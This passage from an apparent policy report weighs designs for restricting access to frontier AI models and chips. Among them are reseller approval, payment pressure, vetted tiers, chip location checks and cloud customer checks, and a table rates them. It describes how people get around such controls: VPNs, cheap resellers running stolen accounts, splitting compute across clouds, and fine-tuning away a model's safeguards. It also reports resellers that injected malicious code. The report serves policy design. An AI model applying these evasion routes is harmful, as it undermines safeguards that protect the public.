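If the measure isn't named in advance, a forecaster could choose the second row and claim near-perfect accuracy, while a critic could choose the third. The American figure is also a share of the time adults spent, whereas the Australian figures count young people who used a platform at all or every day. A child who halved her viewing might not change any of the Australian figures, so some of the agreement may be luck.

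The American study would have been a much worse guide to how Australians kept their access. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the remaining time on complying sites to VPNs, but only 7.4 per cent of Australian children who still had accounts gave a VPN as a reason. A child has no reason to use a VPN if the platform has not asked her age.

This backward test is weaker than a real forecast, because the Australian results were known when the comparison was chosen. Also, nobody could have made the prediction before the age limit began in December 2025, because the American paper is from June 2026.

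A fairer test is possible now, because eSafety planned its twelve-month survey for November and December 2026, and Barnes and colleagues planned theirs for December. A forecaster might predict that eSafety will report past-four-week use of 84 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 78 to 90. She puts the central figure between the level before the limit and the level three months after it began, because other, later surveys suggest that use recovered during the year. If the result is 76 per cent, the range will score 12 + 20 × 2, or 52, and she will have to explain why those surveys were misleading.

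## Choosing designs that hold up

A forecaster who can estimate how people will evade a control can also help choose one that people will evade less. The answers to four questions explain much of the difference between designs.

An access control is more likely to hold up if someone other than the user and the provider sees the transaction. Danish taxpayers, for example, hid almost none of the income that third parties reported. It also helps if the control covers most of the substitutes. British internet users turned to paid services when courts blocked many piracy sites at once, but not when courts blocked only one. Controls are stronger when access can be withdrawn after it is granted, as when a provider closes an account. Nobody can recall a chip from a foreign warehouse. Finally, the lawful route needs to be easy enough to keep ordinary users on it. When American states required age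 checks for pornography, some users moved to sites that ignored the law.

Few designs do well on all four. For instance, a company that asks every customer for a passport creates a useful record but makes the lawful route harder.

### Checks at sign-up and afterwards

Suppose a company has 10 million customers and wants to exclude 1 per cent of them. It asks everyone for identity documents once, at sign-up. The check stops 60 per cent of the excluded users, but 3 per cent of lawful customers leave because they have no suitable document or don't want to upload one. The company has stopped 60,000 excluded users and lost 297,000 lawful customers, about five for each excluded user it stopped. The benefit also fades, because someone who buys a verified account can keep using it.

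A company that keeps watching accounts can limit its document requests to those that look suspicious. Suppose it picks out 5 per cent of accounts, including half of the excluded users. If people respond to the check as before, the company stops 30,000 excluded users and loses 13,500 lawful ones. That is half as many excluded users stopped as before, but the company loses fewer than one lawful user for every two excluded users it stops, and it can check the accounts again next month.

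Providers do withdraw access this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since February 2024, or about two a month. As with closed accounts, the count doesn't show how many networks OpenAI missed.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while a model is in use. Major providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. But Ansari found that the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None was adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single rating.

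Continuing checks also intrude more on privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users far more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. A provider can reduce the intrusion by collecting less data. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary, describes SafetyID, a label that a business can attach to each of its users when it sends requests to OpenAI. OpenAI can then tell the users apart without learning who they are, and can cut off one abuser instead of everyone using the business's account. The label doesn't reveal a user's country or employer, though, so it helps more against misuse than against evasion of a regional block.

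### Approving resellers

When hundreds of people use a model through one reseller, OpenAI may see only one customer. The reseller is the third party that can tell them apart, but an unauthorised reseller has no reason to keep honest records. OpenAI is using its November 2026 approval rule to try to give resellers a reason to keep such records.

The rule doesn't apply to apps that only use a model for their own features. EconoTimes reports that approved resellers must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement. Huxiu interprets the last requirement to mean that a user banned by one reseller should not be able to continue through another. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also forbid customers from using its models' output to train competing models, even on someone else's behalf, which covers a reseller that collects answers for a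 rival developer.

The main penalty, loss of access, should deter an approved reseller with a business to protect, but it will hardly deter one that never applied for approval and already expects OpenAI to close its accounts. A government could also make resellers legally liable, but only those in countries that enforce the fines would have to pay them.

Unauthorised resellers' low prices make it even harder to draw customers back to the lawful route. According to Huxiu, some resellers charge 5 to 30 per cent of the official price because they use pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts. Usage that costs $100 at OpenAI's prices would cost $5 to $30 from these resellers and about $105.50 from OpenRouter, which charges official prices plus a 5.5 per cent fee when customers add money. The extra cost of getting around a control, *k* in the earlier condition for worthwhile circumvention,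 is negative here, so even people whom no rule excludes may prefer the unauthorised service.

They risk more than getting a fake model by doing so. Huxiu cites a test of 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries in which nine injected malicious code and 17 tried to steal cloud-computing credentials the researchers had planted as bait. OpenAI could publicise results like these cheaply, and they might persuade some businesses to pay the full price.

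Approval may also change which models resellers offer. The reseller b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun founded, had more than two million users by July and promotes anonymous payment. Huxiu expects b.ai to either overhaul its business or drop OpenAI's models, since it can't investigate customers it doesn't know. Those customers could switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model with almost no effort.

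Small resellers can fairly complain that approval favours large ones. If meeting OpenAI's requirements cost $500,000 a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 million, roughly OpenRouter's annual rate in May, but half of revenue for a company earning $1 million. Huxiu also expects approval to protect the leading platforms from competition. OpenAI could reduce this advantage by asking less of resellers with few customers, and by publishing its criteria and a deadline for decisions. Its usage policies allow appeals against mistaken enforcement but give no criteria or deadline for approving resellers.

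### Pressure on payment firms

An unauthorised reseller can quickly replace a closed account, but it also needs a way to take customers' money. Research on spam suggests that a payment channel can be much harder to replace than an account.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied 40 organisations over two years. These organisations sold products such as counterfeit software and medicines, and paid independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers. Earlier work by the same group had found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam emails studied.

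Few banks want risky sellers as customers, because a seller's bank has to cover refunds if the seller disappears. Banks that accept them commonly hold back 10 per cent of each seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, a seller taking $1 million a month would have about $600,000 held back. The seller can replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but if it loses its bank, it may also lose the money held there and spend weeks finding another bank.

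To use this weakness, a brand owner buys something from the site, traces the seller's bank, and complains to the card network, which can fine a bank that doesn't act. Krebs on Security reported that the accounts sellers used generally fell out of use within a month of a complaint. McCoy and colleagues found that a focused campaign severely reduced card sales of counterfeit software. A less careful campaign against medicine sellers did less damage, although some organisations closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

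The researchers observed campaigns that companies were already running, so other changes, such as Visa's stricter rules in 2011, may have contributed to these results. The sellers also adapted. In a later talk, McCoy (2016) described payment processors that tried to screen out investigators' test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. A forecaster should therefore expect this kind of pressure to weaken unless investigators adapt too.

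The effect of cutting an AI reseller off from card payments depends on how its customers pay. McCoy and colleagues cite a large online pharmacy that received over 95 per cent of its revenue through card networks. If an AI reseller received only 30 per cent that way, it would keep the other 70 per cent. b.ai gives discounts to customers who pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Sellers on Chinese marketplaces can presumably take payment through domestic firms that have no reason to enforce an American company's terms.

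Lawful resellers could bear some of the cost. Card processing costs a low-risk shop under 2 per cent of its sales, but a high-risk seller may pay 10 per cent or more. If banks treated all resale of AI access as high-risk, OpenRouter's 5.5 per cent fee would not cover the charge. Complaints about particular sellers would harm lawful resellers less than a rule covering the whole trade would.

### More access for vetted users

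Vetted-access tiers make the lawful route more attractive by offering something ordinary customers can't get. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does this for security work, and OpenAI also grants individual partners exceptions for some uses it normally prohibits. For each exception, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The exception covers only that partner and use, so OpenAI can give one organisation a sensitive capability without opening it to everyone.

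Screening is difficult because malicious applicants are probably rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them malicious, and reviewers reject 95 per cent of the malicious applicants and 10 per cent of the honest ones. The reviewers turn away 998 honest applicants and, on average, admit one malicious applicant. If the malicious applicants' chances of admission are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets in. Stricter review would reduce that chance but turn away more honest applicants.

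The best evidence that vetted access helps defenders is that Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. No study has measured how many of those vulnerabilities defenders would have found anyway, or how often vetted users misuse their access.

Applicants bear much of the burden of access controls, in paperwork and waiting. A large bank can prove who it is more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software, or a researcher in a country that the provider doesn't support. A defender who can't get approval may use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did when it was under attack. Providers could help by letting universities and professional bodies vouch for individuals. These bodies would share the work of checking applicants, but they would need something to lose if they vouched carelessly.

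Vetted accounts are also worth stealing. A state-backed group that can't pass the review may break into an organisation that has passed it, so a tier needs continuing checks on how people use it.

### Location checks on chips

Today a smuggled chip keeps working wherever it goes. With a location check, its owner would have to show from time to time that it was still in an approved place. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted computer at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

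The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that Congress may attach to the annual defence bill, would require some kind of check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chip itself. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

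The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on which kind of check the Commerce Department chose. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It lists kinds of checks, including "periodic" audits, and any one of them would be enough to comply. Rehman points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise they may reveal only what the owner wants the inspector to see.

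The same version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. The requirement covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

Even an imperfect check could make estimates of smuggling far more precise than they are now, when they depend heavily on a guessed detection rate. If officials asked the owners of 1,000 randomly chosen exported chips to prove their location and 80 could not, at most about 8 per cent of such chips would be missing, give or take 2 points for sampling error. The true share could be lower, because some of the 80 might be broken.

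CNAS suggests two measures that could support location checks. Exporters and owners would notify the government whenever a controlled chip changed hands, and people who reported smuggling would receive part of any penalty. In a similar American programme for financial crime, whistleblowers get 10 to 30 per cent. The same share of the $252 million penalty that Applied Materials agreed to pay would be about $25 million to $76 million. An employee who knows about a large diversion could gain more by reporting it than by helping to hide it.

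Chipmakers and data centres would pay for the checks, and some foreign buyers might choose chips that nobody can track. The checks would also miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be in their permitted location.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Only the cloud company is likely to know who is renting those chips. Ansari cites a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks identify theirs.

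Such checks suit the training of large models because training them takes so much computing. Suppose a customer wants to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If each H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the customer needs about 3,200 of them for three months. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $14 million. A $5,000 investigation of the customer's owners would add less than 0.1 per cent to that cost, but it would be too expensive to justify for a customer spending $50.

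A volume threshold therefore spares most lawful customers, but it gives others a reason to stay just below the limit. If the customer divides the work among ten cloud companies, each sees only about 320 chips. The companies would notice only if they compared records, and a different shell company may have signed each contract.

People who only use a model through the cloud are harder to check. Ansari notes that they make huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. To check every request, a cloud company would have to spend far more or collect far more private information. To control large-scale training, it could check only who the customer is and how much computing they rent, without reading what they do with it. That information would not be enough to identify an individual dangerous request.

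Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids these checks. The checks are most useful against organisations that need more chips than they can buy.

### Common rules across providers and countries

Excluding a customer from one service achieves little if an equally good one will accept them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) shows that two leading providers still have different rules. If all the leading providers defined excluded customers the same way and shared information about banned resellers, a customer would gain less by trying each provider in turn.

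In the earlier example of a regional block, leakage fell from 82 to 60 per cent when all the comparable providers joined in.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends controlling computing power and access to models and cloud services together, under rules shared by allied countries. It warns that evaders will otherwise use the gaps between countries.

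Layered controls help only against someone who has to get through all of them. If three controls each independently stop half of all attempts, an evader who must pass all three has a 12.5 per cent chance. But a Chinese developer can buy smuggled chips, rent chips abroad or train on an American model's answers. If any one of these is enough and each control covers only one, a developer who tries all three has an 87.5 per cent chance. Adding a control on a fourth route would not help if the other three stayed open. A forecaster should therefore map the evader's possible routes before giving a design credit for having several layers.

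Common rules also do the most harm to lawful users abroad. If every leading provider excludes a country, a programmer there with no connection to its government has no lawful way to use a leading model. She may learn to get around one block and then use the same skill on the others, as Instagram users in China did when they got around the block on Instagram and went on to reach Twitter.

Providers could instead offer individuals in these countries a limited amount of monitored access. The limit would have to apply to each person rather than each account, because the Chinese developers in the campaigns that Anthropic uncovered averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Providers would therefore still need identity checks, and some users would have good reason not to give a passport to a foreign company.

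Governments also need to trust that the rules will last. Chatham House points out that the United States scrapped its broad rule on chip exports in May 2025 and then relaxed some controls, while Congress was trying to tighten them. An ally that changes its law to match American policy may find that the policy has changed again.

### Controls with an end date

These controls are pointless for any task that a freely available open-weight model can already do. Checking passports won't keep someone from getting help that he can download. But for a task that only the leading closed models can do, a control can gain the months until an open-weight model catches up. Kimi K3's failure on all 41 browser flaws shows that such tasks existed in July 2026.

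This suggests a control that ends once open-weight models catch up. The government or company would name the dangerous task in advance, have an independent body test open-weight models on it every month, and lift the control once one of them could do it.

Suppose a control prevents 40 units of harm a month for six months, until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and 5 units a month after that. The control also causes lawful users 10 units of harm a month the whole time. If it lasts a year, its net benefit is 6 × 30 − 6 × 5, or 150 units. If it ends after six months, its net benefit is 180 units. Ending it also frees staff to work on the next dangerous capability.

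The test should use private questions and account for the hardware needed to run a model. A model that needs eighteen H100s may match the restricted one long before most criminals can run it, so lifting the control on the day the new model is released could be too early. The company that sells the restricted model shouldn't run the test, since it may profit from keeping the control or from ending it.

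An end date like this doesn't suit a control meant to keep a rival behind the frontier. The government would have to keep updating the control to cover the newest chips or models, and could drop older ones as they became less important.

### Withholding the capability

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of a model, so there is less to protect. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot AI had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

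Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which could matter in a long attack. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row, and success at each were independent, the chance of completing it would fall from 37 to 12 per cent. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which would make the difference smaller.

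Unlike the other designs, this one still has some effect after the developer publishes the weights. It doesn't require verifying customers or monitoring requests, so it preserves users' privacy and treats people in every country alike. However, defenders lose the ability along with attackers. With a closed model, the developer could keep a full version for vetted users.

The removal can also be reversed. Ansari notes that people can disable a model's internal safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Restoring missing knowledge probably takes more data and skill, but a state-backed laboratory would have both. Removal seems likely to work best for abilities that depend on specialised facts. Much of hacking depends on general programming skill, which developers want to keep, and that may be why the score stayed so high.

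### Rating the designs

The ratings below are judgements of how well each design would keep a restricted capability from three kinds of user until open-weight models catch up. A strong design would make most of these users give up or settle for something worse, a moderate one would substantially hinder or delay them, and a weak one would have little effect. The reseller sells accounts or chips, depending on the row.

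The words in brackets give the confidence in each rating. Confidence is high only where the rating follows from how the design works, medium where there is evidence from a similar control or a closely related field, and low where the rating is based mainly on reasoning. Confidence is low for reseller approval because OpenAI's rule has been in force for only 15 days.

The ratings assume that no other company offers an equally capable model without the control. If one does, a casual user can switch to it, and only rules that apply to every company would prevent that.

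| Design | Casual user | Commercial reseller | State-backed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at sign-up only | Moderate (medium) | Weak (medium) | Weak (medium) |
| Continuing checks on accounts | Strong (low) | Moderate (low) | Weak (medium) |
| Approval of resellers | Moderate (low) | Moderate (low) | Weak (low) |
| Pressure on payment firms | Moderate (low) | Strong if it depends on cards (medium), otherwise weak (medium) | Weak (medium) |
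| Vetted-access tiers | Strong (medium) | Moderate (low) | Moderate (low) |
| Location checks on chips | Not applicable | Moderate (low) | Moderate (low) |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Weak (medium) | Moderate (low) | Moderate for large training runs (low), otherwise weak (low) |
| Common rules across providers and countries | Strong (medium) | Moderate (low) | Weak (low) |
| End date tied to the capability gap | No change until the control ends (high) | No change until the control ends (high) | No change until the control ends (high) |
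| Withholding the capability | Moderate (low) | Moderate (low) | Weak (medium) |
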